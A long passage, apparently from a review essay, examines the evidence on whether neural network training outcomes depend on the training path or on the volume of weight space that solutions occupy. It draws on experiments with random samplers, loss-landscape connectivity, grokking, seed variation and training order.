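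Pakman and colleagues attribute the trend to how much the networks that fit the training images vary in test accuracy. Thirty images rule out few networks, so the remaining ones vary widely, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. With more images, most of the networks that fit have nearly the same test accuracy, so gradient descent has less room to do better. Mingard and colleagues saw a similar trend, with SGD matching the sampler more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

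How much the gap between the two methods narrows depends on the measure, however. With the base network on MNIST, the sampler makes 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent at 30 images, 2.0 times as many at 300 and 2.2 times as many at 600. Gradient descent's lead in percentage points shrinks because both methods make fewer errors, but its errors fall proportionally faster. The ratio also rises between 30 and 600 images for the other two networks on MNIST, though it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. It is therefore too early to conclude from the shrinking lead that the difference would vanish with millions of examples.

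The studies may also have disagreed for reasons besides the amount of data. Yang and colleagues selected networks by their training loss, while Pakman and colleagues counted every network that gave the right labels. Selecting for low loss favours networks whose decision boundary is far from the training images, and that distance accounted for much of what SGD gained in Peleg and Hein's experiment. Pakman and colleagues also acknowledge that two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

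All these teams except Mingard and colleagues compared only test accuracy. Two networks that both get 90% of images right may fail on entirely different images, so equal accuracy wouldn't show that the sampler and SGD produce the same functions. A clear gap in accuracy does show that they produce different functions.

Better networks sometimes occupy more volume than the one training has reached. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) examines networks that fit their training data long before they generalise. It compares them to a liquid that cools too fast and sets as glass instead of forming crystals. Gradient descent lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets trapped among weights that fit the data but don't generalise. If training stopped at that point, the resulting model would depend more on the path training took than on how much volume each kind of network occupies.

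### Width and depth

Making networks wider or deeper helps separate the effect of gradient descent from that of the architecture. Peleg and Hein found that wider networks generalised better when SGD trained them, but not when the sampler guessed them. Random weights were no more likely to fit the data in a wide network than in a narrow one. They therefore credit the benefit of width to gradient descent. Extra layers made the guessed networks worse, and the SGD networks either worse or no better, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. Pakman and colleagues, by contrast, found that the sampler usually did slightly better with more width and had mixed results with more depth.

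Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the answer can depend on the network's shape. They study matrix factorisation, in which a model fills in the missing entries of a table by multiplying several grids of weights together. The known entries help only if the table follows a simple pattern, for example if every row is a multiple of the first. As the grids get wider, guessing gets worse at filling in the gaps, and gradient descent provably does better than guessing. Guessing improves as the number of grids grows.

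In a wide model, each entry of the table is a sum of many random terms, and different entries are almost independent. Drawing random models until one matches the known entries therefore gives almost no information about the missing ones. But multiplying many random grids together makes one pattern dominate the product, so the known entries largely determine the rest. These theorems concern a much simpler model than a modern network, but they rule out the general claims that volume alone always explains generalisation and that it never does.

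### Weaker versions of the volume hypothesis

Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider several versions of the volume hypothesis. In the strongest, training ends at weights w with a probability density proportional to

ρ(w) e^(−L(w)),

where ρ is the density of the starting distribution and L is the loss. They think this is probably false for real networks, and a bowl-shaped valley shows why. Suppose the valley is ten times as strongly curved in one direction as in the other, and the starting points are equally spread in both. By the time gradient descent has shrunk the spread in the gentle direction to 37% of its original size, the spread in the steep direction is down to about 0.005%. The two then differ by a factor of 8,000. With curvatures of 10 and 1, the formula predicts a factor of about 2.3.

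This mismatch may not matter if all the points at the bottom of a valley compute nearly the same function. Scherlis and Belrose therefore propose a version that applies only between valleys, in which training ends in each low-loss region with probability proportional to the volume of its neighbourhood.

They also offer a more flexible version. For two groups of low-loss networks, A and B, the odds of ending in A split into two terms:

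log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

A group's density is how much more likely an average point in it is after training than under the starting distribution. The hypothesis is that the volume term is larger than the density term. It fails in the two-valley example, where A has a third of B's volume but is three times as likely to be the result. A's density is therefore nine times B's, which is larger than the threefold difference in volume.

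The flexible version still allows incrementalism to have a large effect. If A has 10¹⁰ times the volume of B, and training favours points in B by a factor of 10⁵, A is still the more likely result, but the route has changed the odds by a factor of 10⁵. So evidence that volume is the main influence doesn't show that the order of construction has little effect.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate volume by starting at a trained network's weights and measuring how far they can move in many directions before the network's behaviour changes noticeably. They compared a normally trained image classifier with a "poisoned" one that was also trained to do badly on a separate set of pictures. Both fitted the normal training data, but the poisoned classifier generalised worse and had a smaller volume. This supports the claim that poor solutions fill less of weight space. It doesn't test whether the chance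 of training reaching a solution is proportional to its volume, because the extra training pushed the poisoned network towards a poor solution.

Scherlis and Belrose also applied the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimate that random starting weights would give a model with nearly the same predictions about once in 10 to the power of 360 million draws. The method tends to underestimate volumes, and they don't know by how much. But even if the true exponent were 360,000, a thousand times smaller, nobody could find such a model by guessing.

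For networks of this size, Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. That would give almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, and one could compare it with the volume of finished models that show it.

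## Does a space of millions of dimensions always offer a way round?

Carlsmith reports a common argument that incrementalism matters little because, in so many dimensions, SGD can generally find a path from model A to model B if it "would prefer" B. It would prefer B if B has a lower loss, or if something else about training, such as a bias towards simple functions, favours B. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes a stronger version, in which training can reach essentially every lowest-loss solution and ends at the simplest. If that is right, incrementalism affects how long training takes but not which model it produces.

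### Why dead ends should be rare

Gradient descent stops at a stationary point, where the slope is zero in every direction. If the loss curves upward in every direction, the point is a local minimum, and small downhill steps cannot leave it. If the loss curves downward in even one direction, the point is a saddle point, and a slight nudge is enough to restart the descent. The two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 6)² has a saddle point at (0, 0), where the loss is 18. The loss falls if both weights grow together and rises if one grows while the other becomes negative.

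Suppose a stationary point has n independent directions, each equally likely to curve up or down. The chance that all of them curve up is 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for 10 directions and one in 10³⁰ for 100, so with a million weights a trap should practically never occur. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues made this argument for neural networks in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), drawing on results about random landscapes in statistical physics.

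Unlike coin tosses, the curvatures depend on one another. Physicists often model them with a random symmetric matrix, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures. *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices* (Dean and Majumdar, 2008) calculates that the chance of all n eigenvalues being positive falls roughly as e^(−0.275n²). With 100 directions, that is about 10⁻¹¹⁹³, compared with 10⁻³⁰ for independent coin tosses. This kind of dependence makes traps even rarer than the coin-toss argument suggests, because the eigenvalues tend to spread out and so very rarely all land on the same side of zero.

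Another kind works in the opposite direction. In the random landscapes that Dauphin and colleagues discuss, all the curvatures shift together as the loss changes, so stationary points with a high loss have many downward directions and those near the lowest possible loss have few or none. Networks trained with a squared loss behave this way because their curvature is the sum of a part that is never negative and a part that scales with the network's errors. The downward directions therefore disappear as the errors do. In the two-weight network, the curvatures are 6 and −6 at (0, 0), but 13 and 0 at (2, 3), where the network makes no errors.

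A small change in the odds that any one direction curves downward matters a great deal. If each of a million directions independently has a one-in-a-million chance of curving downward, the chance that none does is 37%.

Dauphin and colleagues checked the pattern in small networks trained on shrunken images. Stationary points with higher loss did have a larger share of downward directions. Many curvatures at these points were also close to zero, which means that flat plateaus surround the saddle points. Gradient descent takes tiny steps on a plateau, so a slow run can look stuck.

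The argument therefore explains well why training rarely stops at a very bad model. It is a much weaker reason to expect training to go on to B when A already fits the training data. It also doesn't rule out dead ends at higher losses. The transformers that failed at long multiplication had many dimensions to move in but still stopped improving with half the digits of the answer unlearned.

### Paths between trained networks

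Searches for paths between trained networks give better evidence for a way round. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers from different random starts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. They then took pairs of these networks and looked for a path between the two along which the loss stayed low.

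The search begins with a straight line between the two sets of weights and places a chain of intermediate networks along it. Each intermediate network moves to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so it cannot slide towards one end. Where the loss still peaks between neighbours, the algorithm inserts more networks and repeats the process. After 14 rounds, the training loss was almost the same along the path as at its ends, and the error on new images rose only slightly. The networks at the two ends were different models, since one misclassified at most 70% of the images that the other got wrong. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) independently reported the same kind of connection.

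Draxler and colleagues conclude that the solutions are probably points on one connected low-loss region rather than the bottoms of separate valleys. Spare capacity is a likely reason. In the two-weight network, (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both compute 6x, but every path between them passes through a point where one weight is zero and the loss is 18. Adding a second pair of weights makes the output (w₁w₂ + v₁v₂)x. We can then lower w₂ from 3 to 0 while raising v₁v₂ from 0 to 6, move w₁ from 2 to −2, and lower w₂ to −3 while returning v₁v₂ to 0. If we keep the two products summing to 6, the loss stays at zero throughout. Draxler and colleagues also cite earlier work on a small network, where high barriers between solutions disappeared once the hidden layer had more than three units.

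A stricter test allows only straight paths. The loss barrier is then the highest loss on the line between two networks, minus the average loss of the two networks. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), Frankle and colleagues found in 2020 that this barrier can vanish when two runs start from the same partly trained network and differ only in later randomness, such as the order of the batches.

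Two runs with separate random starts usually have a large barrier between them, but part of it comes from the arbitrary order of the units. Suppose unit 1 detects edges and unit 2 detects colours in one network, and the reverse is true in the other. Averaging the weights gives two identical units that do neither job well. A layer of only ten units has about 3.6 million equivalent orders. In 2022 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the barrier would disappear if the units of one network were first reordered to match the other. Ainsworth and colleagues then developed matching algorithms, called Git Re-Basin, that removed the barrier for some pairs of networks.

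The conjecture holds less widely than that success suggested. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, note that the original demonstration worked only for networks that used a particular kind of normalisation and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. In their own image classifiers, large barriers remained after reordering at the standard width and at twice that width. Later methods removed some of these restrictions. One corrects the tendency of the averaged network's units to vary too little in their responses even after a good match, a fault described in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026). Transformers need matching operations beyond reordering, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) provides them.

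Width seems to matter more than the matching. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that widening the networks steadily improved the averaged model, until it performed as well as the originals without any reordering. But *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that connections after matching get worse as networks get deeper. So straight low-loss paths are found only in some architectures and sizes, while the evidence for curved ones is broader.

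### Would training take the path?

A connected low-loss region shows that no barrier separates A from B, but not that anything would move a network from one to the other. On the route through the four-weight network, the loss and its gradient are zero at every point, so gradient descent that reaches (2, 3) with the second pair at zero stays there. Draxler and colleagues found their paths because they fixed both ends in advance, whereas gradient descent has only the slope at its current position to guide it. Connecting one pair took them about as much computation as training a network.

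Noise in SGD might carry a network along a flat floor by chance, but extra dimensions slow this drift. If every step has length s and a random direction in n dimensions, the typical distance covered along any one direction after T steps is s√(T/n). With a million weights, travelling 100 step lengths in a chosen direction takes about ten billion steps. This is only an illustration, because real noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and B may be a large region that a network can enter from many sides. If the drift were fast enough to cover the whole floor, training would end in each part with probability roughly proportional to that part's volume, as with the random sampler.

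Carlsmith replies that evolution also works in many dimensions and is plausibly still restricted in what it can reach. That is a fair point, but gradient descent can follow much fainter slopes than evolution can, so a sceptic could accept the point and still expect training to find a way round.

A theorem makes the same objection without relying on biology. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* studies tree tensor networks, which extend deep linear networks by letting each node multiply together the signals from its branches. They can compute parity and many other logical formulas. For a squared loss averaged over all possible inputs, and any target that the network can represent, the paper proves two results:

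- Every local minimum is a perfect solution, provided that no other weights computing the same function have a smaller sum of squares.
- From any imperfect point, even one that doesn't meet this condition, a continuous path leads to a lower loss without rising on the way.

The premise of the high-dimensional argument is true here, since a path to lower loss always exists. But these networks can represent every parity function, so full-batch gradient descent cannot learn the whole class in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. The proof relies on the limits of statistical queries, so it doesn't cover SGD with very small batches, although the paper cites an extension to moderate batch sizes.

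The paper suggests that very flat saddle points explain the difficulty. For the parity of all n input bits, it examines a point where the network gives "odd" and "even" equal weight on every input. Within a small distance r of that point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1), whereas near an ordinary saddle point it can fall in proportion to r². With 32 bits and a distance of 0.1, ignoring constants, the loss can fall by about 0.01 near an ordinary saddle point but by at most 10⁻¹⁷ near this one. The paper shows that a downhill path can be so nearly level at the start that it gives gradient descent almost no help, but it does not prove that training gets stuck at this particular point.

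### Grokking

Grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising, is the best evidence that a network can escape an early solution late in training. In *Grokking* (2021), Power, Burda and colleagues reported this jump in small networks trained on tables of arithmetic-like operations.

In one run documented in 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a one-layer transformer learned a form of addition in which totals wrap around to 0 at 53, using half of the 2,809 possible sums as training data. It exceeded 99% accuracy on the training sums after 93 passes through them, but did not exceed 90% on the others until pass 1,637. If training had stopped at pass 500, the network would have memorised its examples but been able to do little else.

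The researcher Neel Nanda worked out what replaced the memorised answers in a similar network. The network had come to arrange the numbers in a circle, which suits arithmetic that wraps around (Quanta Magazine, 2024).

The network usually moves because of weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which gives a flat floor a slope. In the two-weight network, (1, 6) and (2, 3) both have zero loss, but their squares add up to 37 and 13. A network at (1, 6) stays there without weight decay, but with a little it slides along the floor until both weights are close to 2.4. The usual explanation of grokking is that a general rule needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so the penalty keeps pushing the network towards the rule after the errors on the training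 data have almost gone.

Whether this happens depends on the amount of weight decay. PAIR, a research group at Google, trained more than a thousand small models on strings of ones and zeros in which only some of the digits mattered. With too little weight decay, the models memorised but never generalised. With more, they memorised first and generalised later, as weight decay removed the last weights attached to irrelevant digits. With more still, they generalised straight away, and with too much they learned nothing. The outcome also depended on model size and the amount of data.

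Hubinger reads grokking as a sign of low path dependence because the network reaches the exact solution whatever it was doing during the delay before it generalized. In a discussion after his talk, he agreed that weight decay was mostly responsible for pushing the network to that solution. He suggested that weight decay might bring out the architecture's existing preference for simple solutions, or that the gradient might be too weak to change anything without it.

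Grokking shows that training can abandon a solution that already fits the data perfectly, without anyone steering it towards the replacement. That counts against the idea that whatever a network learns first is permanent. But the replacement was better by a measure that training had applied throughout, and the run was long enough for a weak pressure to have an effect. The agreement between runs is also less impressive than it looks, because only one function gets every sum right, so any two networks that generalise perfectly must give the same answers, whatever algorithms they use.

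Even if every training run learned the same algorithm, that would not answer Carlsmith's objection that the order of construction may have selected it. Suppose two algorithms both add perfectly, but the parts of the first are useless until all of them are in place, while each part of the second helps by itself. Every run might memorise, then grok, and end with the second algorithm, even if the first would need smaller weights and would be far more common among random networks that fit the data.

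## Do reruns with other random seeds or settings end in different models?

Training runs that differ only in their random seed usually reach nearly the same accuracy on familiar kinds of input, but they can behave very differently on unfamiliar ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning 100 copies of the language model BERT, all from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower task, here judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and in the order of the examples.

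On new sentence pairs from the same collection as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. A copy that scored 0% judged the second sentence to be implied every time. The copies agreed much more on most other kinds of trick pairs.

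Small differences in accuracy between runs can be luck, because a test set is a sample of the possible questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. Without the variation due to the choice of test questions, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08. Real differences in overall accuracy therefore explain about 7% of the variance for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one. The gap between 0% and 66% is far too wide to be luck of this kind.

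### Separate groups of models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured the loss along straight lines between the same 100 copies. The loss rose between copies that relied on shared words and copies that did well on the trick sentences, but it rose much less between copies in the same group. The larger group used sentence structure, while the smaller one ignored word order. A second task, spotting duplicate questions, produced a similar split.

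Juneja and colleagues call each group a basin, although curved low-loss paths generally still connect networks in different groups. They also tracked the models for duplicate questions during fine-tuning. Models near the edge of the word-matching group sometimes drifted towards the other group, but those near its centre became more firmly settled there, so longer fine-tuning would probably not have removed the difference.

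*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in small transformers trained from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model can do this by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is the correct rule in English, or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. Every question in the training data fits both rules. The rules give different results for "My unicorn that can sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Can my unicorn that sing does move?"

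Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds for each setup. Most six-layer models got all such test questions right, but some got them all wrong. Three-layer models clustered around 70% correct because they followed neither rule consistently. The training data also contained ordinary statements, some with a structure that favours the English rule. With more of these statements, more models learned the English rule, but some learned the wrong rule even when all the statements favoured the English one.

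They also found two clusters in a pretrained language model. They took a model with half a billion weights, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, and trained each version on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, almost every version scored near zero because it didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero while another reached at least 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, every version scored around 25% or better. The training losses formed a single smooth peak, so the split into two groups wasn't visible in them.

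These clusters can make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size. Suppose the chance of learning a skill rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size then has a 36% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed.

### How small a difference is enough

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small a difference between two training runs can be and still produce different models. They trained an image classifier, paused training at a chosen point, copied the network and slightly changed the copy's weights. Both networks then continued training on the same batches in the same order, with all other randomness fixed, so any further divergence came from the change. They made some changes in the direction of a single extra gradient step and others in random directions.

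At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their starting scale was enough to produce a large loss barrier between the finished networks. Changing a single weight could do the same. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the starting scale produced any barrier.

The two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 6)² shows how such a small change can matter. Gradient descent from (0.001, −0.0009) ends near (2.45, 2.45). If each starting weight is 0.0001 lower, it ends near (−2.45, −2.45). The two starting points lie on opposite sides of a ridge, and gradient descent magnifies the difference between them. But both final networks compute 6x, so networks with very different weights can behave identically.

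Kwok and colleagues therefore used four measures of divergence:

| Measure | What it compares | Result of changing the weights early |
|---|---|---|
| L² distance | The two sets of weights | Grew during training, but not exponentially |
| Loss barrier | The loss on the straight line between the networks | Large |
| Loss barrier after reordering | The same, after matching up similar units | Still large |
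| Angular CKA | How the networks' late layers respond to the same images | Responses less alike than after later changes |

Reordering the units did not lower the barrier, so the networks were probably not the same model with its units shuffled, although a better matching method might show that they were. For the image classifiers trained from scratch, averaging the two networks' outputs also improved accuracy more when their internal responses differed more, which suggests that they made different mistakes. However, their overall accuracy was similar, and the four measures don't cover behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input, where McCoy and colleagues found the largest differences.

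Sensitivity also depended on the setup. Larger batches, a slower rise in the learning rate at the start, and wider, shallower networks made training more stable. Combining the slower rise with wider, shallower networks helped further but did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the very start of training. Pretrained networks tolerated much larger changes than randomly initialized ones, but more pretraining didn't always help. On two language tasks, the BERT version with the most pretraining ended with the largest barriers.

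### Language models trained from scratch

In most of these language experiments, the copies shared pretrained weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) instead started all the weights from random values and compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Nearly all the seeds of a given size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The exceptions were two of the largest models, which had sudden jumps in their loss and ended with lower scores.

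The models agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Between seeds, it settled at about 0.5. If four answers are equally common, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models pick the same answer on only 62.5% of questions. These small models get many questions wrong, so they have more room to disagree than models that answer almost everything correctly.

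Other training recipes fail more often. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models that differed only in their starting weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, which is about the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 19 or 20 possible next tokens. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Seeds can therefore affect even the loss, although these three are better described as failed runs than as different but equally good solutions.

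Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds per size from the same collection as van der Wal and colleagues to track when models become alike. They compared the probabilities p and q that two models give to each possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

This is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It changed in four phases:

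1. Until about step 16, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability.
2. From step 16 to 256, they became more alike as they learned how common each token is.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use context.
4. After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did.

The loss fell throughout, even while the models were becoming less alike. This can happen if they learn different things first. Suppose there are 100 patterns to learn, and one model has learned 50 of them while another has learned the other 50. Both predict better than they did at the start, but they agree with each other less. Once each has learned all 100, they agree again.

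The models agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, their predictions ended further apart than before training. An average over all text can therefore hide large differences on the words with the fewest training examples.

### Structure that runs share

Some internal structures, such as induction heads, appear reliably. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. For example, if "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, it helps the model follow a later "Harry" with "Potter". Fehlauer and colleagues found that models stopped diverging around the time they became better at using earlier text, a usual sign that induction heads are forming.

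Van der Wal and colleagues also report that models of every size began to give non-random answers around step 1,000. Earlier studies had found induction heads and several other circuits forming at about this stage or soon after. Van der Wal and colleagues did not trace these circuits in each of their 50 runs, so the evidence that the seed doesn't affect the timing is partly indirect. One commenter on Hubinger and Hebbar's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* counts the regular timing of induction heads as evidence against path dependence, but adds that the timing is very sensitive to how a model represents the positions of tokens. If both points are right, the timing would depend on the setup even though it is stable across seeds.

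Broader comparisons also find similarities. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measured how closely each layer of a language model resembled every other layer, and the resulting patterns correlated above 0.99 across three seeds. This shows that the models distributed computation across their layers in a similar way overall, but two models could match on this measure and still use different circuits within each layer. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work showing that trained language models can keep identifiable fingerprints of their random initialization.

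Comparisons of finer details depend on the measuring tool. Researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split a model's internal activity into separate features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tests the effect of changing only the autoencoder's seed. When the autoencoder had room for 512 features, 92% of them had a match in the rerun, but with room for 32,768, only 55% did. Some of the apparent difference between two language models' features may therefore come from the autoencoders.

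### Other optimisers and starting weights

Changing the optimiser can affect which solution training finds, as well as how fast it gets there. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three scrambled versions of the MNIST digits, one after another. They compared plain SGD with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and Shampoo, which also accounts for how changing one weight affects the slopes for others. Even when the networks started from identical weights, those trained with Shampoo had internal responses that varied in fewer independent directions. They also did better on average across the three versions, because they forgot less of the earlier ones.

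Pascanu and colleagues suggest that SGD moves many weights too far and then has to correct them, which spreads what the network learns over more of its capacity. They tuned each optimiser separately, so a poorly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the results. But they present the experiments as illustrations, and such small networks can't show how large the effect is in a modern language model.

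Starting weights can matter even more than architecture if someone chooses them for the purpose. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, compared four architectures using meta-learning. This method practises on many small tasks and adjusts the starting weights and step sizes until a network can learn a new task of the same kind in a single step. In one experiment, the networks had to tell 20 handwritten characters apart after seeing five examples of each:

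| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned start, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 74% | 95% |
| Transformer | 12% | 90% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a plain layered network) | 29% | 75% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 8% | 26% |

The transformer was 62 percentage points behind the convolutional network with random starting weights, but only 5 points behind with meta-learned starting weights. On a simpler task, learning rules about the colour and shape of objects, the differences between architectures almost vanished. The benefit of meta-learning did not extend to very different tasks. Networks trained on modular arithmetic with moduli up to 20 did badly with moduli from 21 to 40, whatever their architecture.

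The experiment shows how much starting weights can influence what a network learns, but it doesn't show that ordinary seeds have such a large effect. Meta-learned weights come from long training, whereas two ordinary seeds give untrained weights drawn from the same random distribution.

### Comparing reruns with the random sampler

Differences between seeds don't by themselves show that step-by-step construction matters. If training acted like the random sampler that Carlsmith describes, reruns would still differ, because each would be a separate draw. Suppose 80% of seeds learn the English rule for forming questions. If 80% of randomly drawn networks that fit the training data also follow the rule, step-by-step construction hasn't changed the odds. If only 10% do, it has changed them a lot, even though the seeds vary by the same amount in both cases. Zhao and colleagues' experiment measures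 how often trained networks follow the rule, but not how often randomly drawn ones do, and its networks are far too large to find by guessing weights at random.

The butterfly effect, in which a network's early steps largely settle where it ends, is not necessarily stronger evidence. Training would still match the sampler's odds if the share of starting points that lead to each rule equals the share of suitable weight space that the rule fills.

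Agreement between runs is just as ambiguous. Language models may all form induction heads because most networks that predict text as well as they do contain them, or only because training can easily build induction heads from what a model has already learned.

Comparing optimisers is more informative. If two of them fit the same data equally well but produce a behaviour at different rates, they can't both match the sampler's odds. Pascanu and colleagues' comparison doesn't quite meet this condition, because their networks ended with different accuracy on the earlier versions of the digits. The question-forming task would suit this test, because both rules fit all the training questions. If one optimiser led to the English rule in 80% of runs and another in 60%, 80 seeds each would probably be enough to detect the difference.

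## Does the order of training leave a lasting mark?

Unlike differences between seeds, a lasting effect of training order would be direct evidence against the random sampler, whose results cannot depend on order. Suppose a certain behavior appears in 70% of networks that learn task A before task B and in 40% of networks that learn B first, and both groups end up fitting the same data equally well. The sampler would produce that behavior at a single rate, so the rate for at least one of the two orders must differ from the sampler's by at least 15 percentage points.

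Ordinary training shuffles its examples, but engineers choose the order of a language model's larger stages, such as pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Two orders with the same final phase

A network that has just finished task B may have partly forgotten task A, so comparing A-then-B with B-then-A mostly measures forgetting. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Ertuğrul Mutlu dealt with this by adding a shared final phase. He trained pairs of small image classifiers from identical starting weights. One network in each pair learned the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

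A pair counted as matched once both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Within 10,000 updates, 16 of the 20 pairs did so. Mutlu then compared their internal responses with a history score:

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂)/2

CKA measures how similarly two networks respond to the same images, and here it is computed at each of two late layers. It equals 1 when the responses match perfectly, even if the units are in a different order, so H is 0 when the networks match perfectly.

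| Condition | Pairs | Mean history score |
|---|---|---|
| When first matched | 16 | 0.139 |
| After 10,000 shared updates | 20 | 0.153 |
| After 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.190 |
| Upright and rotated digits as the two tasks, when first matched | 5 | 0.162 |

The score did not fall with longer training, though five pairs are too few to show that it rises. The matched networks also labeled about 3% of images differently. Each mislabeled only about 1.5%, so they seem to make mostly different mistakes.

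However, the experiment has no control pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but with differently shuffled batches. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training can lead two runs to different solutions, so almost any early difference may produce a score of 0.139. The scores therefore show that shared training doesn't erase early differences, but they don't show that task order has a systematic effect.

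A follow-up test gives better evidence of a systematic effect. Mutlu froze the networks and trained a new output layer on their internal activity. With 50 labelled examples per digit, the networks that had started with 0 to 4 did better in 15 of the 20 pairs, by about half a percentage point on average. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to them about 2% of the time. With 500 examples per digit, the difference shrank to 0.09 points, so both kinds of network contained nearly the same usable information.

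Part of the persistence may come from the training setup. The networks used ReLU units, which output zero and pass back no gradient when their input is negative. Replacing them with units that always pass back some gradient lowered the score after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115, although with five pairs this is only suggestive. The networks also trained without weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero and usually drives grokking, so nothing pushed steadily against internal differences that didn't affect the loss. The effects of earlier training might fade faster in larger networks with weight decay.

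### A hundred early steps

Briefly changing a training setting can also have a lasting effect. In an online debate about path dependence, one participant trained a two-layer network, 500 units wide, to separate points in a toy dataset. For about the first 100 steps, they used L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights that pushes many of them to zero. For at least 5,000 steps after they removed the penalty, the network's decision boundary remained different from the one it learned without any penalty.

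The participant was answering the argument that the path can't matter much because training runs are so repeatable. Almost every random start may lead to the same result, and a simple intervention may still lead to a different one. Selecting an outcome that occurs in one run in 10¹⁵ takes about 50 bits, equivalent to 50 yes-or-no choices, and a hundred steps with a penalty can easily supply them. The other person agreed that this was possible but wouldn't call it path dependence, because the path hardly matters across the runs that training normally produces. They disagreed mainly about the term. On Hubinger and Hebbar's list, this case is sensitivity to early interventions without variation between seeds.

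A similar test on language models is harder to interpret. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) studies direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A setting called β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored −0.12 on the paper's measure of logic, while models trained only at 0.01 for 200 steps scored +0.29. The first group trained for twice as long, which could explain the difference even if the training at 0.02 had no lasting effect. The comparison also used only five seeds.

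### Blurred images and warm starts

Animals that cannot see properly during a certain period early in life may never develop normal sight. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports a similar effect in image classifiers trained on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the switch came too late, final accuracy stayed lower no matter how long training continued.

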